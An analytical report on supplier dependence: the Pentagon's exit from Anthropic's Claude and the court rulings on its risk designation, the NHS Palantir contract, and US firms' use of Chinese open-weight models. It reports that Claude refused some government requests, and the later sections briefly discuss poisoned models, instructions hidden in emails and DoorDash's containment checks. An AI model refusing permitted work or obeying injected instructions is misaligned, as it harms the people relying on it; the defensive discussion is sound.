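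Defence companies also had to find out where they used Claude. The Pentagon told them to report their reliance on it and start phasing it out. Mayer Brown found that by July, different agencies, and even different offices of one agency, were asking contractors to certify different things. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. For example, if a programmer used Claude to write part of a logistics program, that code remains after Claude is deleted from the programmer's computer. The company then has to work out whether the Pentagon objects only to having Claude in its systems or also to anything made with Claude's help.

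### Conflicting accounts of the outcome

The 180 days, counted from 5 March, ended on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Sources told the BBC in late September that Claude was still in Maven. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

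Michael and the BBC's sources can't both be right unless they meant different things. Palantir holds Maven contracts with several national security agencies, so some installations may have changed over before others, or Claude may have remained available after the main workflows had switched. Michael was well placed to know, but he had led the negotiations and written the risk assessment, and a quick, painless migration would make his work on both look better. The October announcement is consistent with either account.

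If the department finished in October, it missed its own deadline by a month or more but easily beat the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had suggested. That figure may describe the normal pace of approval, whereas Vincent describes this migration as fast-tracked. An organisation can shorten an exit by spending more, taking people off other work or testing less. All three have drawbacks, and those of testing less may not become visible until something fails.

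Officials and users also differed about the replacements. Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. This doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints about Grok in March, because the companies released new versions in between. But Michael was summarising other people's opinions, and he had a stake in the result.

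One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents, connect their own software to the models or use AI in their email. Claude would presumably have faced the same limits there, so the difference is weak evidence that the replacement models are worse. The department would have to time the same tasks on Maven before and after the switch to learn how much the change of model itself had slowed work.

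Meanwhile, other parts of the government were growing closer to Anthropic. In April the company announced an initiative to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity and offered government partners access. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. Ten days after the announcement, senior White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on Mythos. The government's distrust of Anthropic seems to have weakened when the company had a model the government badly wanted.

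### What the courts said about distrust

The two designations were based on differently worded laws with similar purposes. Section 3252 of the US military code dates from a 2010 effort to protect military systems from hackers and saboteurs. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 covers federal agencies more generally and sends legal challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

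| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | the same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | unlawful | upheld, 2–1 |

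Lin examined the practical risk that Anthropic posed to the Pentagon. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model does not change by itself. Updating it means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon tests first and can decline.

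The government did not dispute this evidence. It dropped the claim about interference during operations and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It still argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but other technology suppliers could do the same. Lin concluded that "trust" was the only ground unique to Anthropic, and that the department distrusted Anthropic because the company had asked questions and publicly criticised the government.

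Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that an open disagreement about contract terms did not make a supplier an adversary under Section 3252. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

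Lin's procedural findings would be useful to any organisation judging a supplier. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no sign that he had. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. A negotiator who has argued with a supplier for three months is poorly placed to judge whether it is dangerous or just stubborn.

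In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied mainly on things Anthropic does openly. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

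In the majority's view, training a model to refuse a task is a way of "manipulating" its function. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but they held that the law applied to the company's actions regardless of its motives. They also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential, not for its opinions, and that the company had a fair chance to respond.

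Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported. In her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that Congress had meant to target threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

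The majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because the law before her was narrower, but it also saw the same facts differently. Lin regarded the CDC's trouble as a solved problem with a commercial product that the Pentagon did not use, while the majority counted refusals of this kind against Anthropic. Lin noted that the government had not shown its own tests to be inadequate, but at the hearing in Washington, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

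The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning leaves little room for building trust through tests, because a test can only examine an existing version and the supplier can always train another. Every AI company can do this, so the majority's case against Anthropic in particular depends on the company's record of restricting its models and its stated wish to prohibit certain uses.

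On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Frazier (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words supported the opposite reading. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

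The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the ban still applies to companies' work for the Pentagon. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### How good were the Pentagon's reasons?

The best argument for the Pentagon is that commanders need to know in advance that a system will carry out a lawful order. If a missile defence system fails to fire, the people below are in the same danger whether the cause was a bug or a principle. Michael stated in court papers that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but no military could plan around such a call. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly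 argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

The Pentagon also argued for going beyond an ordinary cancellation because ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other companies sold to it. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem and that the usual rules on subcontractors seemed able to deal with it.

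Anthropic could say that it had told its customer what the product should not do. The same two restrictions applied while the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work, signed a large agreement with it and gave it only good reports. The company could not interfere with the installed models, and it had offered to help the department leave. If a supplier that announces its restrictions gets the label meant for saboteurs, other suppliers will have a reason to keep quiet about theirs, and the military will discover them at a worse time.

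The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, because a customer can believe everything Anthropic said and still not want to build critical systems on a product whose maker rules out some lawful uses. The argument is a weaker reason to treat the company as an urgent threat, since the department kept using Claude in a war.

The department could also have contained part of the risk by keeping the version of Claude it had already tested and refusing any new one until it was satisfied. This would have dealt with the fear of hidden changes, but it would have left the department with an ageing model in a field where, as Michael remarked, the leader may change every month. It also would not have addressed the two restrictions that originally caused the dispute.

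### What several suppliers would have changed

Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies.

If the department had done so in 2025, it would have avoided some of the trouble. A second model, already approved for classified networks and familiar to staff, could have taken over simpler tasks within days, and fewer people would have gone back to Excel. The department would also have had less reason to threaten to compel Anthropic, because it could have let its agreement with the company lapse and bought more from another supplier.

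A spare supplier costs money, however. In the earlier decision model, leaving cost 12 million. Suppose that keeping a second model approved and in use costs 0.5 million a year and halves the exit cost. Over five years the organisation pays 2.5 million to save 6 million if it leaves, so the spare pays for itself only if the chance of leaving is above about 42%. The spare is worth more if it also prevents price rises or covers for breakdowns. For a military that can't do without its targeting software during a war, 12 million would be far too low an estimate of the exit cost, and keeping a spare would be an easy choice.

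Even if the department had used several suppliers, someone would have had to rebuild and retest the prompts, workflows and agents that developers had built around Claude, unless the department had paid to maintain each one on two models from the beginning. Contractors would still have had to search their products for Claude. A second supplier would not have protected Anthropic from the designation either, if Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of the company.

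The deeper doubt about opaque models also remains. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so the Pentagon now has to worry about hidden changes from several companies instead of one. Comparing the models' answers may help it catch a fault in one of them, but it has more versions to test.

Dependence on AI in general may even grow. One official told Vincent that they would not look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. A team under that rule can lose any one model without much harm, but it will get less practice working without AI. Maven still runs on Palantir's software whichever model it uses, and replacing Palantir would be a much bigger job than replacing Claude.

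## The NHS and Palantir's data platform

Palantir, the American company behind the Pentagon's Maven system, also supplies software that English hospitals use to schedule operations and find free beds. Two committees of MPs wanted the National Health Service (NHS) to drop it in early 2027, when the first three years of Palantir's contract end. On 16 November 2026 the government decided to keep it until March 2029 and to start buying a replacement in the meantime.

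### What the platform does

To book an operation, a hospital may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theatre. The Federated Data Platform shows both together. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes it as a layer on top of existing systems that does not copy everything into a central database. Each participating NHS trust (which runs hospitals or other services) and each participating integrated care board (which plans and pays for services in its area) has its own instance, or copy, of the platform and controls the data in it. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, has another instance for planning. Patients' names and NHS numbers are supposed to be removed from local bodies' data before it reaches that instance.

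Much of this is ordinary data software. The AI comes from a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS* (2026), a written answer to an MP, lists its uses as summarising information, reducing administration and helping to build the pipelines that carry data between systems. One tool helps staff summarise a patient's stay when they leave hospital. The NHS could probably replace the model behind that tool fairly easily. Replacing Foundry, the Palantir software underneath, would be harder because the NHS and its suppliers have built their tools for waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges on it.

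A hospital that lost the platform would still have its patients' notes, because these stay in separate record systems, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. How much the loss would affect it depends on what it used before. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, told a hearing in June that the platform had helped organisations that used to rely on spreadsheets and paper (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). His own care board doesn't use it, because its existing system can do the same work and also includes records from GPs and social care. Hennessy agreed that the organisations building from scratch on Palantir's software, which had the most to gain, were also the most likely to get stuck with it.

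### What the NHS would keep if it left

The £330 million usually given as the contract's price is a forecast of spending over seven years. NHS England pays for the services it uses and has not committed to the full amount, according to the award notice reproduced in UK Spending's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2024). Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) put the cost of the first three years at £182 million.

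Under NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), the contract ends after three years unless NHS England gives at least 90 days' notice of an extension, so ministers could have ended it by doing nothing. Ayub Bhayat, the official responsible for the platform, told the committee the reverse, that NHS England would have to give notice if it was *not* extending. Politicians and journalists often call the early 2027 expiry a "break clause". NHS England can extend the contract by two years and then twice by one year, which would take it to March 2031.

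Letting the contract expire is also the cheapest way to leave, because NHS England would then owe Palantir no termination payment. It can end the contract at any time before that without giving a reason, but it would have to make the payment.

Layla Moran, who chairs the committee, asked whether the platform was like a Netflix subscription, so that what Palantir had put together would disappear once the NHS stopped paying. Some critics go further and say that the NHS would leave with no software or intellectual property at all. The contract is more generous than that:

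| Item | Owner | After the NHS leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | NHS | Palantir must stop using it and return or delete it as the NHS directs |
| The NHS's standard data model, and products the NHS built | NHS | The NHS keeps them |
| Software written specially for the contract | Palantir | The NHS has a permanent free licence to use and change it |
| Foundry | Palantir | The NHS's licence ends after any handover period |

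The last row weakens the two above it, because a tool built to run on Foundry isn't much use without Foundry. Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault, where each hospital has its own deposit box and the bank supplies the tools. A customer who changes banks can take the contents of the box but has to leave the tools. If the NHS left Foundry, its staff would still know what they had built, but they would have to rebuild much of it.

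According to Powell, both Palantir and NHS England say the contract has safeguards against lock-in, and it does. Palantir must hand over data in any format the NHS reasonably asks for and let a replacement supplier use its software free of charge on the same terms as the NHS. These terms remove some legal obstacles to leaving but do not cover the cost of rebuilding tools or retraining staff.

The data model is an agreed way of describing things such as dates, patients and beds, so that a record means the same in every hospital and a new supplier can read it. This makes its ownership important. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised MPs to get a warranty that the model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property. He also pointed out that Palantir will have learned a lot about how hospitals work. The contract lets Palantir keep its know-how, which would be a big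 advantage in a future tender.

### Why people distrust Palantir's role

Some of the distrust is about Palantir itself rather than its platform. Palantir works for the Israeli military and for US immigration enforcement, and its co-founder Peter Thiel is hostile to the NHS. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found "a clear mismatch with UK values", in a passage quoted in Good Law Project's *MPs call for government to kick Palantir out of the NHS*. No test of the software could answer this objection. The contract doesn't help much either, because Palantir's promise not to damage public trust in the NHS covers only what it does in relation to the contract, not its work for other governments.

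Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, told MPs that the NHS could not choose suppliers by political preference. That is a reasonable rule for a public buyer, but a supplier's reputation can also affect how well its product works. Officials privately warned the health secretary in 2025 that Palantir's reputation would put NHS trusts off using the software, according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. Patients can't choose which software their hospital runs, but they can opt out of some data sharing. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that James Frith, who succeeded Gill, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was causing people to opt out. There were about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. Each one leaves a small gap in the data the NHS uses, whether or not the patient's reason is sound.

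People also worry about who can see patient data. Hospital data passes through a holding area before it reaches the national instance. Martin Wrigley, an MP who joined the June hearing, said that data in the holding area still identified patients and that NHS England had given Palantir's engineers administrator access without requiring permission for each project. Gill replied that every user needed a legitimate purpose, that access was time-limited and that NHS England logged it. The official privacy assessment had mentioned only NHS staff, although outside support staff also had access. Gill apologised for the error but later in the session called it a clarification.

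The NHS can contain this risk to some extent. The contract prohibits Palantir from using patient data to develop its own products, and NHS England requires personal data to stay in the UK. Outside contractors have to renew their access every three months, and a team at NHS England audits the access logs. Wrigley objected that this amounts to NHS England auditing itself. The NHS could appoint an independent auditor without changing supplier, which would be a fairly cheap improvement.

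### The evidence on benefit

In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Palantir*, the government told the House of Lords that more than 100,000 extra patients had been seen and that hundreds of thousands had safely come off waiting lists. Hospitals didn't necessarily treat everyone in the second group. Hennessy explained that better data helps a hospital find people on its list who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. Removing them is useful, but the remaining patients won't necessarily be seen sooner.

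The larger problem is that the claims compare hospitals with their own past, and many would have improved anyway as they recovered from the pandemic. Wrigley, citing the *BMJ*, said that Chelsea and Westminster, a hospital often held up as a success, measured its progress against the period just after the pandemic.

*Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that NHS England has since admitted it cannot show "cause and effect". Hegarty works for Foxglove, a campaign group that wants Palantir out of the NHS. But according to The Week, the Office for Statistics Regulation reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, finding that NHS England lacked enough evidence to credit the platform directly with improvements in performance.

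NHS England said that the platform's discharge tool had cut delayed discharges by 15%. The Health Foundation, a think tank, compared hospitals that used the tool with hospitals that didn't and found "no noticeable improvement" in those that did. This comparison is more informative because it accounts for national trends, but it could still mislead if the hospitals that adopted the tool differed in other ways, such as having older systems.

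Foxglove's own figures are weaker. It found that nearly a third of trusts using the theatre-scheduling tool performed fewer operations afterwards. This is another before-and-after comparison, and a strike or a closed ward could produce the same result. The number also did not fall at more than two-thirds of the trusts.

NHS England counted 139 trusts as "live" on the platform in June 2026, but 52 of them (37%) used none of its applications, according to a health department official cited in the *London Review of Books*. Rob Thompson, the department's chief technology officer, had told MPs that the 139 trusts indicated demand for the platform. Wrigley replied that trusts had no option, which Thompson denied. According to Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026), the government says it has not formally mandated the platform, although its planning framework for the NHS "reinforced" the platform's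 role. A trust might well sign up under those conditions without wanting the product.

Better evidence will arrive too late for the 2026 decision. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, is due to publish a review of the rollout and its costs this winter. The final report of Imperial College London's independent evaluation is not due until 2029. NHS England awarded the evaluation contract only in early 2026, about two years after the platform's own contract began. If it had commissioned the evaluation at the start and introduced the platform to trusts in a random order, it could have had good evidence by now.

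### The government's decision

Frith told Parliament that the procurement would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. He wanted more choice and "less dependence on any single supplier". UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029* reports that he called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination" and promised that the new contract would require common standards and systems that work together. British and foreign companies will be able to compete, but Frith did not say whether Palantir would be one of them.

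The government's reason for waiting was continuity of care. Thompson had said in June that if the NHS changed supplier, it would have to stop developing tools on the old platform while the new one caught up, and would be giving up a system that worked for one it had not yet tried. Palantir's British executive vice-chair, Louis Mosley, had said that using the break clause would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). Palantir later said that the government's decision was good for patients and that the company would expand its investment in Britain over the next two years.

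The two committees wanted to leave sooner for different reasons. The science committee was concerned about the whole public sector's reliance on a few suppliers. Its 3 June report called Palantir's growing presence an unacceptable point of weakness (Local Government Lawyer, *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*, 2026) and recommended an in-house replacement or another supplier. The health committee wrote to Gill on 9 July that finding an alternative by spring was in the "interest of public confidence", according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* (2026).

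The government can reasonably worry about losing a platform whose benefits it can't demonstrate, because a tool that is no better than the one it replaced can still be disruptive to remove. A ward that has moved its discharge list onto the platform needs another list on the day the platform goes, even if patients leave no faster than they did before. In the decision model, such a system has a yearly advantage, b, of about zero and a substantial exit cost, K, so its users may be right to take their time leaving.

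However, how long the NHS should wait depends partly on the platform's benefits. An extra year with it would be worth a lot if it were saving many lives. If it does little good, waiting another year only postpones the cost of moving and needs some other justification.

### Could the NHS have left in 2027?

The health committee's timetable was probably unrealistic if it meant having a complete replacement in place by spring. Bhayat told MPs that the original purchase took more than 15 months, although newer procurement law might allow a quicker one. Hennessy thought in June that it was not too late, depending on what the NHS wanted to buy. Shadbolt was confident that British companies had the talent but less sure about the timescale.

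Foxglove argues that ministers didn't need a replacement by then. Hegarty cites a schedule to the contract under which Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends, so that services continue while the NHS moves. The main body of the contract supports the general point, since it provides for a "Termination Assistance Period", extends the NHS's licence for Palantir's software to cover it, and applies its arrangements for an orderly handover whether the contract expires or ends early. A government review had reportedly concluded that replacing Palantir within four months was impractical, which was true but did not settle whether the contract should end.

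If Foxglove is right about the 24 months, the NHS could have let the contract expire in March 2027 and still kept Palantir's software running until March 2029, the date the government chose. Letting it expire would have forced the NHS to start looking for a replacement at once and given it a strong reason to stop building on Foundry. The extension allows the NHS to wait until late 2027 to start looking, and Palantir can keep adding users and tools.

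The extension does help the NHS by keeping the support period in reserve. If the NHS had started that period in 2027, any delay beyond March 2029 would have left it with no contractual right to the software.

A procurement that begins between July and December 2027 and lasts 18 months will finish between January and June 2029. The NHS will have chosen a supplier before Palantir's contract ends only if the procurement starts by the end of September 2027. Thompson told MPs that changing systems of this kind takes one to three years. Some of that work can overlap with the procurement, but he said the NHS could not plan the move in detail until it knew who had won. Some hospitals are therefore likely to be using Palantir's software in 2030, whether through the support period or another extension.

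### Will waiting make it easier to leave?

The NHS has used bridging contracts before. Palantir began working for it in 2020 with a Covid contract worth £1, according to Computing's *'Stitch-up': NHS England awards Palantir £25m contract in closed process*, and later received £23 million for managing Covid data. In December 2022 NHS England extended Palantir's work for six months at £12 million while it bought a "replacement for the current service", according to the notice on BidStats, *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023). In June 2023 it gave Palantir another 12 months, worth £24.9 million, to move its products from Foundry to whichever supplier won the new contract (NHS England, 2023, notice published in July). Palantir's consortium won that contract in November 2023.

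The competition may still have been fair. Palantir may have made the best bid, and a supplier whose software already holds the data and whose staff know the customer can honestly offer a cheaper and safer start. But that advantage grows with each extension, and it will be larger in 2029 than it was in 2023.

Open standards could reduce the NHS's dependence on Palantir. If every hospital describes its data in the same NHS-owned format, a rival can connect to all of them without working out each one separately. Hennessy praised NHS England for the shared data model and called it a critical step. Data standards help less with the tools built on top, which also contain rules about who sees a list, who can change it and what happens next. Unless the NHS records those rules in a form that other software can use, a new supplier will have to work them out again. NHS England also points to its Solution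 Exchange, where other companies can offer applications for the platform. This gives hospitals more choice, but Shadbolt doubted that it was yet a genuine marketplace, and applications made for the platform may tie hospitals to it more closely.

A standard in the 2027 tender will govern what the next supplier builds, but it won't convert what hospitals build on Foundry before then. If new users and tools raise the exit cost by 20% a year, it will be 44% higher after two years, and standards will have to cut it by about 31% to return it to where it started. The 20% is invented, but NHS England could estimate the real figure by counting the tools each trust relies on and pricing the work of rebuilding a few of them.

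Experience elsewhere in the British public sector is mixed. Gill confirmed to MPs that the housing ministry had recently left a contract with Palantir, and said the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme had too. According to *One end date is not an exit*, by the blogger europeanpowell, the ministry says it saved millions. This is encouraging, but a housing department is a much simpler customer than a health service with separate instances of the software in more than 100 trusts, some of which use it to run their wards.

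Other bodies have become more dependent on Palantir. The Ministry of Defence signed a three-year agreement with the company in 2022. Europeanpowell reports that at the end of 2025 it signed another without a competition, for £240.6 million, more than three times the value of the first. The ministry used a legal exemption for cases where technical reasons rule out competition. The national electricity grid operator used the same exemption, reportedly because its critical processes now relied too heavily on Palantir to consider another supplier. Dependence had become a lawful reason not to look for an alternative, and the NHS could make the same argument in 2029.

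The NHS has some ways to avoid this without waiting for the tender. Because trusts have separate instances, they don't all have to leave together. The 52 that used no application could presumably go first at little cost, and since NHS England pays for what it uses, leaving gradually should save some money along the way. Good Law Project, which campaigned against the contract, wants the government to help NHS organisations choose other systems now. Greater Manchester's care board already has one, and Hennessy named Leeds, Dorset, Kent and others as areas with their own established data systems.

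The work needs staff, though, and Hennessy said that local NHS bodies had lost data specialists to voluntary redundancy during the latest reorganisation. National policy has also been pushing hospitals towards the platform. In its October 2025 planning framework, NHS England expected hospital, community and mental health providers to be using the platform's core products by 2028/29, a financial year that ends in the same month as Palantir's contract. NHS England has since told trusts that they may keep better local tools, and Gill said in June that she would be happy to look at the plan again.

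## Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

When the NHS leaves Palantir, it will lose the software that its tools run on, but a company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even after a dispute with the developer. Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, and two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives fear that the United States will find it hard to stop using them.

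John Moolenaar, chair of the select committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The rental site Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, gave them documents and briefings. Much of what the chairmen report about these companies is therefore the companies' own account, given to politicians who disapproved of what they were doing.

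Cost is a large part of the models' appeal. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, published on the national security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a fragment of text that a model processes). In August, 60% of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own servers.

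### What the companies told the committees

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb also told the House committees that it could adapt open-weight models much more freely than proprietary ones.

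In July, Airbnb had said that its AI activity ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. This may well be true, since the committees' figures show how much work Qwen does at Airbnb, not its share of the company's AI activity.

DoorDash engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. A large company can spend $5,000 on a fairly small project, so DoorDash may not have depended on all 25.

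Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has since told the committees it will "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, which doesn't commit it to much. But SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train. Cursor therefore has a possible substitute within its corporate group and a commercial reason to switch, even if it trusts Kimi completely.

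### Why one model takes six months to replace

DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most of its uses of Chinese models to alternatives almost immediately. One model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months to replace. The difficulty of replacing a model therefore depended on what DoorDash had built around it.

Suppose a delivery company uses one model to draft replies to restaurants and another to count the items in photographs of shop shelves. An employee reads each draft, so the company can switch drafting models immediately and staff will notice if the new drafts are worse. But the counts go straight into the software that decides which products customers can order. Engineers have tuned that software to the current counting model's typical errors, such as missing items at the back of a shelf. A new model that is more accurate overall could still cause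 trouble by making different errors, so the engineers would have to retune and retest the software.

DoorDash also already runs a model that could replace its Chinese one. In July its co-founder Andy Fang wrote that the company's AI code reviewer sends easier work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, ComplexDiscovery reported. In DoorDash's tests, this pair performed better and cost less than the two other Anthropic models the company had used before. If DoorDash had to drop Kimi, it could presumably send everything to Fable and pay more.

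That extra expense is easy to overlook because it recurs every year and isn't part of the exit cost. A company that spends $100,000 a year on tokens from a Chinese model could pay as much as $3 million for the same number from an American one. The gap would often be smaller, because 30 times is the extreme and a stronger model may need fewer attempts. Even so, a company that could leave within a day may still have a good financial reason to stay.

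The six-month figure is DoorDash's own estimate. The company had reason to understate it to reassure the committees that DoorDash wasn't dependent on China, but also to overstate it to discourage them from proposing a ban.

### What a company gains by running the model itself

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid one. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no practical way to take them back. The table compares the companies' position with that of a customer who sends requests to the developer's own servers.

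| Concern | Developer's online service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cuts the customer off | The model stops working | The model keeps working |
| The developer receives the customer's data | With every request | Only if something else sends the data out |
| The developer changes the model | Possible without notice | Only if the customer installs a new version |
| The model has learned bad habits or has hidden faults | Yes | Yes |
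| The developer tightens its terms | Affects current use | Mainly affects later versions |

The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor. This is a good answer to the fear that customers' data will end up in China, and the committees themselves accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces that risk. But a model behaves in much the same way wherever it runs, so moving it to an American server won't fix any flaws from its training, such as being bad at detecting fraud or prone to following instructions hidden in an email.

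A company also cannot find such faults by reading the weights, which are billions of numbers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that the weights do not reveal what material the developer trained the model on or whether somebody had poisoned it. The company has to test the model's behaviour, as it would with any other model.

A Chinese developer keeps most of its power through its control over later versions of its models. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The investment firm Sequoia expects that if the releases stopped, existing products would keep working but gradually fall behind. A company would then have months or years to find a substitute, whereas ChatGPT's Italian users lost access overnight.

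Open weights also make customers less dependent on any one American supplier. Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights assure companies that they won't get locked into a single provider. The chairmen conceded in their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in a House Homeland Security Committee press release, that Chinese models can offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary suppliers. Airbnb depends on the American companies that host its copies of Qwen, but it could change hosts without changing models because several hosts can run the same weights.

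### How DoorDash contains the models

DoorDash told the committees that it treats all of a model's inputs, outputs and proposals as untrusted. It also checks the model files and uses several overlapping safeguards.

DoorDash first checks the model's files. Some file formats can contain instructions that a computer carries out when it opens them, so opening a downloaded model could install malicious software. DoorDash allows only secure formats. It also compares cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters the file, even slightly. A matching hash shows that DoorDash has the file it meant to install, but the hash will also match if the developer put a fault in the original.

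The other precautions apply while the model is working. A customer's message might contain text designed to take control of the model, so the inputs are untrusted. The model might also produce something false or harmful, or propose an action it should not take. Suppose it processes a complaint about a cold pizza and proposes a $400 refund. An ordinary program can check the order and block the refund because the pizza cost $18. This check works whether the model made a mistake, was manipulated by the message or had a fault from the start.

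This kind of containment suits actions with clear limits. It works less well for Airbnb's case summaries, because a summary that leaves out a guest's complaint about a broken lock looks just like a good one. Airbnb would have to check summaries against the original cases, and it could check only a small fraction of the 250,000 produced each day. A daily sample of 500, or 0.2%, should be enough to measure a common error but would probably miss a rare one for some time.

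Cursor customers who distrusted Chinese models could have reviewed code from Composer 2 more carefully, but at first they didn't know they were using one.

### Tracing a model that has a new name

The chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other companies buy. The final buyer may not know where the model came from. Hashes won't reveal the origin, because adapting a model changes its weights and therefore its hash, and neither will payment records if nobody has paid the developer.

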